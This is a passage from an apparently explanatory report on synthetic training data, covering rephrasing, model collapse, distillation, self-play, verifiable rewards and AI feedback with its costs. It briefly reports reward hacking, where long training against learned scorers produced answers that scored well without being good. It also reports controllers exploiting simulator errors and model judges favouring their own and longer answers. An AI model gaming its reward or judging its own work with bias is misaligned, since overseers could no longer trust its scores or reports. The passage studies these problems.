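Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Mistral-7B therefore uses around 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each token it reads or writes when rephrasing text. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a rephrased token takes only 7.8 × 10⁹ FLOP. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on it takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so rephrasing adds less than 5% to the computation.

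Maini and colleagues report that rewriting 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU-hours. They estimate about 6,000 GPU-hours for one training run of their largest model, although the training speed they give implies about 10,700. By either figure, the rewriting took more GPU time than the training run it was supposed to shorten. It can still save compute overall if a developer trains several models on the same rewritten text, or one much larger model.

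The rewriting model can be small. Kang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B produced better training text than the 3-billion-parameter version, but the 70-billion version did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse. In *BeyondWeb*, the gains from using a larger model mostly levelled off at 3 billion parameters. This suggests that rephrasing does not work mainly by passing on the rewriting model's knowledge, since larger models should then have helped more.

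### Expanding a small collection of documents

An important fact usually appears on many web pages, but it may appear only once in a company's manuals. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, studied this harder case with 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. When they first continued training Llama 3 8B on the documents themselves, the model answered questions about them less accurately than before, possibly because training on such a narrow range of text damaged its general command of English.

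Their alternative, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in a document. GPT-4 then receives the document again with two or three items from the list and writes about how they relate. A document with 50 items has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so even a short document provides many combinations to write about. The procedure turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million.

After training on this text, Llama 3 8B answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the documents, up from 39.5%. Guessing would give 25%. Simple rephrasing was clearly behind by 38 million tokens, where Yang and colleagues stopped it. They attribute the gap to its lack of variety. The original model scored 60.4% when it could look up relevant passages while answering, so EntiGraph gave about 80% of the improvement that lookup did. Combining the two raised the score to 62.6%. For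 a developer who only needs answers about a few hundred documents, lookup is probably simpler.

### Training on artificial sequences first

Some researchers begin training with a short stage, called pre-pretraining, that uses no natural language. The model might read strings of correctly closed nested brackets. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, instead used grids of cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. The rule for these changes is a small neural network with random parameters, and a program writes out successive grids as a sequence of tokens. The language model has to work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one, and the researchers hope this ability carries over to language. They reported that 164 million such tokens improved later language modelling by up to 6% and sped it up by up to 1.6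 times.

Stern and colleagues reproduced a 5.4% gain in one of these experiments. When they then changed the scale of the random numbers that initially represent each token, the model without pre-pretraining improved by 9.0%, and the gap between it and the pre-pretrained model disappeared. At least in that experiment, the artificial data had mostly been compensating for poorly scaled starting values.

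The artificial stage still helped some models that had a better starting point. When Stern and colleagues added it on top of the normal training budget, it helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text, but the gain was gone by 1 billion tokens. When the stage shared a fixed compute budget with natural text, it did not lower the loss where fresh text was plentiful, including for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens.

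One possible reason is that the models forgot their earlier training. Their predictions of brackets and grids got worse as soon as training on natural text began. Mixing the artificial sequences into every batch prevented this, but did not clearly improve predictions of ordinary text. On a grammar test in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), models scored 79.6% after ordinary training and 0.6 points lower after starting with brackets, a difference within the reported spread.

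### Can a model create information?

A natural objection to all synthetic data is that a model learned everything it knows from its training data, so its output cannot contain anything that the data lacked. Information theory has an exact version of this, the data-processing inequality. If W stands for facts about the world, D for the gathered data, and S for synthetic data that a model made from D alone, then

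I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. No amount of computation gets around this.

The inequality limits what an ideal learner could extract, but language models extract much less. Yang and colleagues show the difference with a simple mathematical model, in which documents mention many items and directly state a small number of relations between them. For example, one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, but none connects A with C. The learner memorises the stated relations and infers nothing. The generator picks pairs of items at random and, when a chain of stated relations connects them, writes out the chain and its conclusion.

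Suppose there are 1,000 items and each is directly related to two others on average. The documents then state only about 0.2% of all possible relations, but in this model about 63% follow from them by some chain. Synthetic text that states these implied relations can raise the share the learner knows from 0.2% to about 63%, but no further, because no chain connects the remaining pairs. Real language models already make some of these inferences on their own, so the gain in practice will be smaller.

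Maini and colleagues likewise concluded that rephrasing helps a model learn faster but doesn't give it new knowledge. On specialised subjects, a model trained on their rephrased data did only about as well as TinyLlama, a model of similar size trained on far more text.

New information can still enter a synthetic dataset from outside D, for example through filtering. If a model writes eight answers and a checker keeps the best one, the choice adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and how useful those bits are depends on the information built into the checker. A classifier may reflect the judgements of the people who labelled its training examples, and a program that tests code reflects its author's knowledge of what the code should do.

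Retrieved sources can also supply facts that the generating model lacks. GPT-4 wrote EntiGraph's output with each source document in its prompt, and the facts came from those documents. Without access to the articles, GPT-4 answered 51.3% of Yang and colleagues' questions correctly, fewer than the much smaller Llama model did after training on EntiGraph's output, so GPT-4 cannot have supplied all the knowledge from memory.

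A generator can also add information from its own training data, sometimes without anyone intending it. Maini and colleagues' largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A model trained only on rephrased text scored 44.0%, compared with about 34% for one trained on the original pages. They suggest that Mistral-7B was correcting errors as it rewrote the pages. The same problem affects the table from *BeyondWeb*. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the continuations there, and Llama 3 models had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 750 times the experiment's whole supply. The continuations that matched new web text may therefore have contained other web text that Llama retained from its training.

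### Distillation and borrowed computation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the standard form of distillation in 2015. For each piece of text, the teacher model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the student model trains to match all of them. The loss is

loss = −Σ q(w) × log p(w)

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. In ordinary training, q is simply 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the rest.

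The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a single token does. After "The patient has a history of", a teacher might give 30% to "diabetes", 20% to "asthma" and almost nothing to "Tuesday". A student can learn these proportions in one step, but would have to see many similar sentences to learn them from ordinary text. This form of distillation requires access to the probabilities, and in its simplest version both models must use the same set of tokens. If a developer can only buy text from a teacher, the student trains on that text instead and learns less from each token. Rephrasing is similar to training on a teacher's text, except that a source page determines most of the content.

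The savings from using a teacher model are smaller once the teacher's own training is counted. Training an 8-billion-parameter teacher on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, while training a 1-billion-parameter student on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰, some 6,000 times less. Someone also had to gather the teacher's 15 trillion tokens. A developer who downloads the teacher for free does save, but part of that saving comes from resources another organisation spent. The field as a whole saves only to the extent that many students share one teacher.

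Such borrowing is common. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data (data for the stages after pre-training) for Inkling, which it released in July 2026. Distillation helps a developer catch up cheaply, but it is less clear how far it can take a developer who already has the best model, since no stronger teacher exists.

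### Model collapse

The best-known study of repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models is by Shumailov and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and used it to generate a new dataset of the same size. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on the new dataset, used that copy to generate another, and repeated the process. Over the generations, the models predicted real text less well and their output became repetitive and strange, which the researchers called model collapse. Rare material tends to disappear first, because a limited sample often misses it and the next model then cannot learn it. The damage was minor when they kept 10% of the original data in every round.

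A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the real data follow a bell curve with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Each "model" consists of the mean and variance of ten numbers. Generation 1 fits ten real numbers, then draws ten new numbers from its fitted curve, and generation 2 fits those. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean always lies in the middle of the sample, the result is on average only 9/10 of the true variance. The shortfall repeats in every generation, so after t generations the expected variance is

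(1 − 1/10)^t

which is 0.35 after ten generations and about 0.005 after fifty. With 1,000 numbers in each sample, the variance would still be 0.95 after fifty generations. Larger samples slow the collapse but do not prevent it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers keep their old data. They compared training each generation of models only on new synthetic data with training it on that data plus all the earlier data. In linear regression, which is simple enough to analyse exactly, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When data accumulated, the error never exceeded π²/6, or about 1.64, times its value in the first generation. They found a similar pattern in experiments with small language models and image generators.

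Accumulation helps the bell curve for the same reason. By generation k the pool holds ten numbers from each of k rounds, so a new batch makes up only 1/k of it and moves the pool's mean by 1/k as much. The expected loss of variance falls with the square of that, and the expected variance becomes

(1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/(10 × 2²)) × (1 − 1/(10 × 3²)) × …

The terms 1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … add up to π²/6, so the total loss is limited.

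| Generation | Expected variance, old data replaced | Expected variance, old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.85 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.84 |

Dohmatob and colleagues responded later that year in *Strong Model Collapse*. As Kang and colleagues summarise it, even 1% of synthetic data in the training set can cause collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues derived this result for simple statistical models and observed it in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. However, they used "collapse" more broadly, to include error that stays bounded, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues had shown, but stops falling as the dataset grows.

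Both can be true at once, as the bell curve shows. If 99% of the numbers are real and 1% come from a model whose variance is 0.9, the fitted variance approaches 0.999 instead of the true value of 1, and adding more numbers in the same proportions doesn't remove that error of 0.001. But the random error in a variance estimated from n numbers is about √(2/n), which falls to 0.001 only when n reaches 2 million. In smaller samples, random error is a bigger problem than the synthetic numbers. It is unknown whether language models trained on trillions of tokens have passed the corresponding point.

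Larger experiments since then give some reason for optimism. Kang and colleagues found no degradation from one round of training on rephrased text. When they extended their fitted curves to unlimited parameters and data, every mixture of web and synthetic text had a lower predicted loss than web text alone. They describe the poor results from textbooks as consistent with model collapse, but narrow coverage could also explain them. A textbook written from a few keywords covers a narrower range of subjects and styles than the web does, which would raise the loss on other text even if the textbook contained no errors.

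But Kang and colleagues tested only a single generation and no models above 3 billion parameters, so their results are much more relevant to Dohmatob and colleagues' claim than to Shumailov and colleagues' procedure. Developers keep old web crawls and choose and filter their synthetic data, which makes their practice closer to accumulation than to replacement. They have less control over new crawls, which contain an unknown amount of unlabelled model-generated text.

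### How much synthetic data developers report using

Developers often say they use synthetic data but seldom say how much. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported substantial use of rephrasing or gains from it. The *Kimi K2* report says the model was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens but doesn't say what share was rephrased. It also describes synthetic data as a route to further scaling that is still under investigation, and lists factual accuracy and unintended toxicity among the open problems.

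Microsoft reported that synthetic data made up 40% of the training tokens for Phi-4, its 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, and that rewritten web text made up another 15%. Alibaba reported in 2025 that earlier Qwen models had generated trillions of the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3. The high-quality synthetic part of Nvidia's public Nemotron-CC dataset contains 1.5 trillion tokens.

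These figures do not measure how much gathered data was saved. A trillion rephrased tokens may come from a trillion tokens of web pages or from a tenth as many rewritten ten times, and the reports seldom make clear which. Phi-4's high share of synthetic data may also be unusual for its time. Kang and colleagues observe that developers have relied on synthetic data more for small models than for the largest ones, and in their experiments its advantage narrowed as models grew.

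## Simulation, self-play and automatically checked tasks

Rephrasing and distillation begin with text that people or earlier models have produced. A system can also learn by trial and error if a computer can calculate the outcome of its actions and score it. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the system makes an attempt, a program returns a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The developer uses compute to generate attempts instead of collecting examples of good performance, but someone still has to supply the rules of the game, the simulator or the program that checks the answers.

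### Self-play in board games

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. Early versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). Their successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Within months, AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi as well.

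Both programs use a neural network that receives a board position and produces a probability p for each possible move, along with a prediction v of the result. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, 800 of them in AlphaZero's training, and spends more effort on the promising ones. Because the search looks ahead, its own move probabilities π are usually better than the network's. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

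loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p + c × (sum of squared parameters)

where the sum Σ runs over the possible moves and c is a small constant. The squared difference makes the network better at predicting who will win. The part with π has the same form as the distillation loss, with the search as the teacher and the network as the student, and the part with c is a form of weight decay. A better network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

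The search turns computation into training data, and the gap between teacher and student can be very large. Go players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. In tests reported by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The table compares the full program with its predecessors. (TPUs are Google's own AI chips.)

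| Program | Used human games | Elo rating | Chips used to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

Dropping human games does not explain the whole difference, because the networks had also improved. Silver and colleagues found that a newer network design added over 600 Elo points, and combining two separate networks into one added around 600 more. In their fairest comparison, they trained the same design once on expert games and once through self-play. The network trained on expert games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-play program beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Master, which used the new algorithm but also human games and hand-designed features, lost to AlphaGo Zero by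 11 games to 89.

AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself over those 40 days. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* lists it and AlphaGo Master as the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. That much compute would train a language model with 29 billion parameters on 580 billion tokens, following the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. No language model was trained with that much compute until two years later.

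Most of the processors used to train AlphaZero generated games for it to learn from. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network on them. The program played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on hand-written chess knowledge, and the finished version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Against the shogi champion program Elmo, it won 90 games out of 100 and lost 8.

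AlphaZero's self-play came close to completely replacing gathered data, but under unusually good conditions. The program was given the exact rules, so it could compute the result of any move and determine who had won each game. A developer also has to pay for training again for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Training robots and cars in simulation

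No rulebook gives the exact result of a robot's movements, so a simulator can only approximate the real forces. Engineers can run thousands of copies of the simulator at once, but a controller trained there may learn to exploit its errors, such as a slightly wrong friction value. The usual protection is domain randomisation, which varies friction, weights, motor delays and lighting over wide ranges from one attempt to the next. A controller that succeeds in all these versions is more likely to work in the real world, because the real world should resemble one more version.

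OpenAI's Dactyl project of 2018 measured how much randomisation helped and how much more computation it required. A robotic hand had to turn a block to a series of requested positions. To do this well in the simulator, the controller needed about 3 years of simulated experience without randomisation and about 100 years with it. The 100 years took around 50 hours to simulate on 6,144 processor cores and 8 GPUs. On the real hand, the controller trained without randomisation typically failed at the first position, while the one trained with it reached a median of 13 positions in a row. The same controller reached a median of 50 in simulation, the most the test allowed, so much of its performance was still lost in the transfer to the real hand.

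More recent projects often mix simulated and real data. For GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots released in March 2025, Nvidia generated 780,000 simulated movement sequences, equivalent to 6,500 hours of demonstrations, in 11 hours of computing. It had only 88 hours of recordings from its own humanoid robots, though it also used public robot data and videos of people. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run such simulations, reported that adding the simulated sequences improved performance by 40% compared with real data alone. This comparison doesn't show how well a robot trained purely in simulation would have performed. The simulated sequences were variations on a smaller number of human demonstrations, so the method is partly data augmentation using a physics engine.

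Apple researchers reported in 2025 that a driving controller trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated self-play, with no recordings of human drivers, beat earlier systems on three benchmarks. Those benchmarks were also simulations, so the result doesn't measure how much performance would drop on a real road. The controller received the positions of nearby cars directly, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors.

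### Language models and verifiable rewards

Mathematics and programming tasks, like board games, have results that a computer can check. A program can compare a language model's final answer with the correct one, or run its code against a set of tests. The resulting score is called a verifiable reward, and no person has to judge each output.

*DeepSeek-R1*, a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives an unusually clear account of the method. In training its model R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) had the model write 16 answers to each question. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Leaving the format aside, each answer then gets an "advantage",

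advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model currently gets right some of the time, but not always.

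Developers had normally begun this stage by fine-tuning on worked solutions, many of them written by people. DeepSeek skipped that step because it thought human solutions might keep the model from finding better methods. It also did not use a neural network to score the reasoning. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although DeepSeek had not used examples to teach it to do so.

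*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra compute at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of what DeepSeek had used for pre-training.

The inputs still contained a lot of human work. The underlying model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books, including a lot of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also lists about 80,000 reasoning questions with answers or tests, but the true number may be higher, because the stated number of training steps and passes implies around 208,000. For 7,655 programming-contest problems without public tests, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate tests, and the developers used people's correct and incorrect submissions to select the useful ones. In other settings,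 building a suitable training environment takes substantial work.

R1-Zero's output was also hard to follow and mixed Chinese and English. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which annotators helped to write and check, and later a much broader set of training data. The AIME score first fell to 59.0%, then recovered through further reinforcement learning and ended at 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero's. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero only 24.7%. The human examples and other additions made the model much more useful to ordinary people, though they did little for its mathematics.

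### Systems that write their own tasks

Computation might also replace human-written questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a pre-trained model proposes small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. In some, it must work out a program's output from a given input. In others, it must find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The system runs each proposed program and rejects the puzzle if the code fails, is unsafe or gives different results on different runs. Running the code also supplies the correct answer.

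The model earns one reward for solving puzzles and another for proposing puzzles that it solves only sometimes. The second reward discourages both trivial and impossible puzzles. The developers reported that this training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks by 10.2 points. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one, so the method helped larger, more capable models more, at least over that range.

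Running code gives reliable answers but limits the system to tasks that code can express. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues presented later in 2025, removes this restriction. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions, another answers each several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. Scores improved at first, but as the questions became harder, the share of most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. A majority vote adds no information from outside the model, so when the model is consistently wrong, training reinforces the mistake.

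### How far more reinforcement learning helps

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours studying how scores rise with reinforcement-learning compute. They trained mostly on a set of 53,000 mathematics questions, and measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 questions that they held back. Extra compute meant going through the same questions more times. Unlike repeated text in pre-training, a repeated question produces new answers each time, though eventually the model gets nearly all of them right and has little left to learn. The scores followed an S-shaped curve,

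R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent, M is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of comparisons their preferred recipe had a B of about 2. With that value, the curve gives:

| Compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Half of M | 20% |
| M | 50% |
| 2 × M | 80% |
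| 4 × M | 94% |
| 8 × M | 98.5% |

The last doubling in the table accounts for less than 5% of the gain. The researchers tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model. They then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the later scores were close to the prediction.

The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. In one setup, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Increasing the output limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute, and was on course for a much higher score. When returns flatten, a developer can therefore often do better by changing the model or the recipe than by continuing the run. Finding the right change takes research,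 and many of the methods that looked best in small training runs turned out to be worse than the alternatives when more compute was used.

Many developers may not have reached the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that it usually appears only beyond the compute budget of most training runs. Within the range people use, a simpler law fits about as well: each doubling of compute adds the same number of points to the score. In mathematics, this law reliably predicted scores at up to twice the compute used to fit it. It can't hold indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100%.

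There is also a limit to how fast reinforcement-learning compute can grow. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. A developer starting from R1-Zero's 3.75% of pre-training compute would reach 37.5% after one tenfold increase and almost four times pre-training compute after two. Reinforcement learning would then use most of the training compute, so it could grow only about as fast as the total.

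### New abilities or existing ones

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward can only strengthen answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. Some researchers conclude that it draws out abilities from pre-training and adds none. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2025, using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

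pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem. With many attempts, sometimes hundreds, the original models caught up and often solved more of the problems.

Suppose, for example, that the original model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%, but with 256 attempts it now solves only one of the two.

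A model could get some correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the difficult cases by hand and found valid reasoning in most of them, so luck is probably not the main explanation.

By contrast, ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours, much longer than was usual. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, the training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Perhaps the earlier runs were too short. AlphaGo Zero also shows that reinforcement learning can create abilities, since it started with random moves and ended up preferring corner sequences that no professional had known. But even random Go players produce a winner in every game, so there is always something to learn from. A language model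 with random parameters would essentially never write a correct proof or program, so its reward would stay at zero.

*DeepSeek-R1* comes close to the sceptics' view, attributing the result to substantial reasoning potential already present in pre-trained models, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can unlock. If that is right, this kind of training can replace many worked solutions but not the pre-training text, and it will stop improving the model once the model reliably does what it could previously do only occasionally. The evidence so far seems to favour this view for short training runs but does not settle the question for long ones.

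### Tasks without a clean check

All these methods need a program that can check whether an attempt succeeded, and the obvious objection is that most valuable work has none. Tests for realistic software engineering existed, but they took so long to run that DeepSeek made little use of reinforcement learning there, and R1 improved little on such tasks. Results can be erratic even when checks are available. The forecasts in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics because training was noisier.

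For writing and general conversation, DeepSeek used neural networks that scored each answer. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good. A learned score only approximates quality, so its errors matter more as a developer uses more compute to maximise it. AlphaZero could train on millions of games without this problem because the rules of chess determine exactly who wins.

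Some tasks that are hard to check automatically can be made checkable by changing how the answers are written. *DeepSeek-R1* excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. DeepMind had already found one solution in 2024 with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Together with a geometry system, AlphaProof scored 28 of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days of computing.

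DeepSeek returned to proofs in ordinary language in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2. Experts graded an initial set of proofs, and the developers trained a model to imitate their grading. They then had the model check new proofs many times, and by the last rounds of training these checks had completely replaced expert grading. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students.

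So developers can sometimes build a missing checker with more compute and a limited amount of expert work. But proofs are a favourable case, because mathematicians who read one carefully usually agree on whether it is correct. Good editors can disagree about whether an essay is any good, which leaves no settled standard for a checker to learn.

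## Replacing human annotators with model feedback

Developers have traditionally paid people to judge answers that no program can check. Annotators write demonstrations, which are good answers for a language model to imitate. They also compare pairs of answers and grade finished models. Another language model can now do much of this work for a small fraction of the price, with developers paying for compute instead of wages. Developers still pay for human work, but more of it now comes from experts.

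### How a model takes over the comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score r, so that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

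Equal scores mean an even chance, and a 2-point lead for A means an annotator would choose A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. RLHF already saves some labour, because the reward model can score millions of answers that no annotator has read.

AI feedback replaces the annotator's choices as well. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for this purpose. People first wrote a list of principles, the constitution. The model answered a prompt, criticised its answer against one principle, rewrote it and repeated this with other principles. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the final versions. Next, a model read a prompt, two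 answers and a principle, and picked the answer that fitted the principle better. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices, and reinforcement learning proceeded as before. Human comparisons were still used to judge helpfulness, and the model's to judge harmlessness.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) directly tests this substitution by comparing reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers trained a small Google model, PaLM 2 XS, on comparisons made either by people or by the much larger PaLM 2 L. People preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the RLHF model's 73% of the time. They were evenly split between the RLAIF and RLHF summaries. The two models were also about equally helpful in conversation, but the RLAIF model gave harmless answers 88% of the time, against 76% for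 the RLHF model. When the AI judge was the same size as the model being trained, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, so the method does more than pass on a stronger model's abilities.

### The price of 100,000 comparisons

In 2023, the same researchers estimated that a human comparison cost $0.67, based on Google Cloud's charge for classifying that much text. A GPT-4 comparison cost $0.06, including a second run with the answers in reverse order. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated $1.30 for a human comparison, based on what an earlier project had paid its crowdworkers. Their synthetic examples cost about $0.01 for helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries, including both writing and judging the text. Lambert's rough figures for 2026 are $1 to over $10 for a person and less than $0.01 for a model.

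| Source of the prices | 100,000 human comparisons | 100,000 model comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $67,000 | $6,000 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | $130,000 | $1,020 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | $130,000 | $1,940 |
| Lambert | $100,000 to over $1 million | under $1,000 |

These totals leave out substantial costs, including recruiting and training annotators and paying for some work that buyers cannot use. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. The crowdwork cost $40.98 per 100 examples but $93.33 per 100 usable ones, because the researchers also paid workers whose answers they discarded.

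The model prices leave out the work of writing guidelines and checking the judge against people, as well as any human comparisons used to train the judge. They may also be too low because, as *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* points out, AI companies currently sell their services at a considerable loss. Models would probably still be cheaper than people. Even at ten times the price, Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness examples would cost about $10,000, against $130,000 for human ones. Models are also far cheaper for simple labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that classifying a TikTok comment costs 8.3 cents with a person and about 0.1 cent with GPT-5.2.

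A cheaper comparison may also be less useful for training. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by spending equal budgets on human and synthetic data to train three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. $1,000 would buy 769 human examples or nearly 100,000 synthetic ones. Synthetic data did at least as well at every budget up to $1,000, though most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. They then raised the budget for human data alone to $13,000. Two of the three models now did better on helpfulness than with any amount of synthetic data tested, but none did better on summaries. One widely used human dataset also did much worse than another, even after cleaning.

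The results suggest that synthetic data is the better choice on a small budget and that human data may be worth adding on a large one, although simply mixing the two did not help in these experiments. A model graded all the results, which could favour training data that a model had also judged. Banerjee and colleagues checked this grader against two members of their team. It agreed with them 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, but the check covered only 50 pairs of answers per task.

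### Biased judges

Lambert describes human comparisons as noisy but fairly unbiased, and model comparisons as consistent but biased. Noise is easier to remove than bias. If five annotators are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Repeated queries don't correct a model that always prefers longer answers, because it makes the same mistake each time.

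Model judges' preference for longer answers has been well measured. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues told a GPT-4 model to answer either briefly or at length. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the instruction. Using a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been equally long narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Human raters also favour longer answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the models trained on AI and human feedback both wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and a similar correction cut their win rates among human raters from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%.

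Some judges also favour their own answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. They cautioned that they had too little data to be sure of the cause. Using a judge from a different developer should reduce the problem, but models trained on each other's output may favour similar answers.

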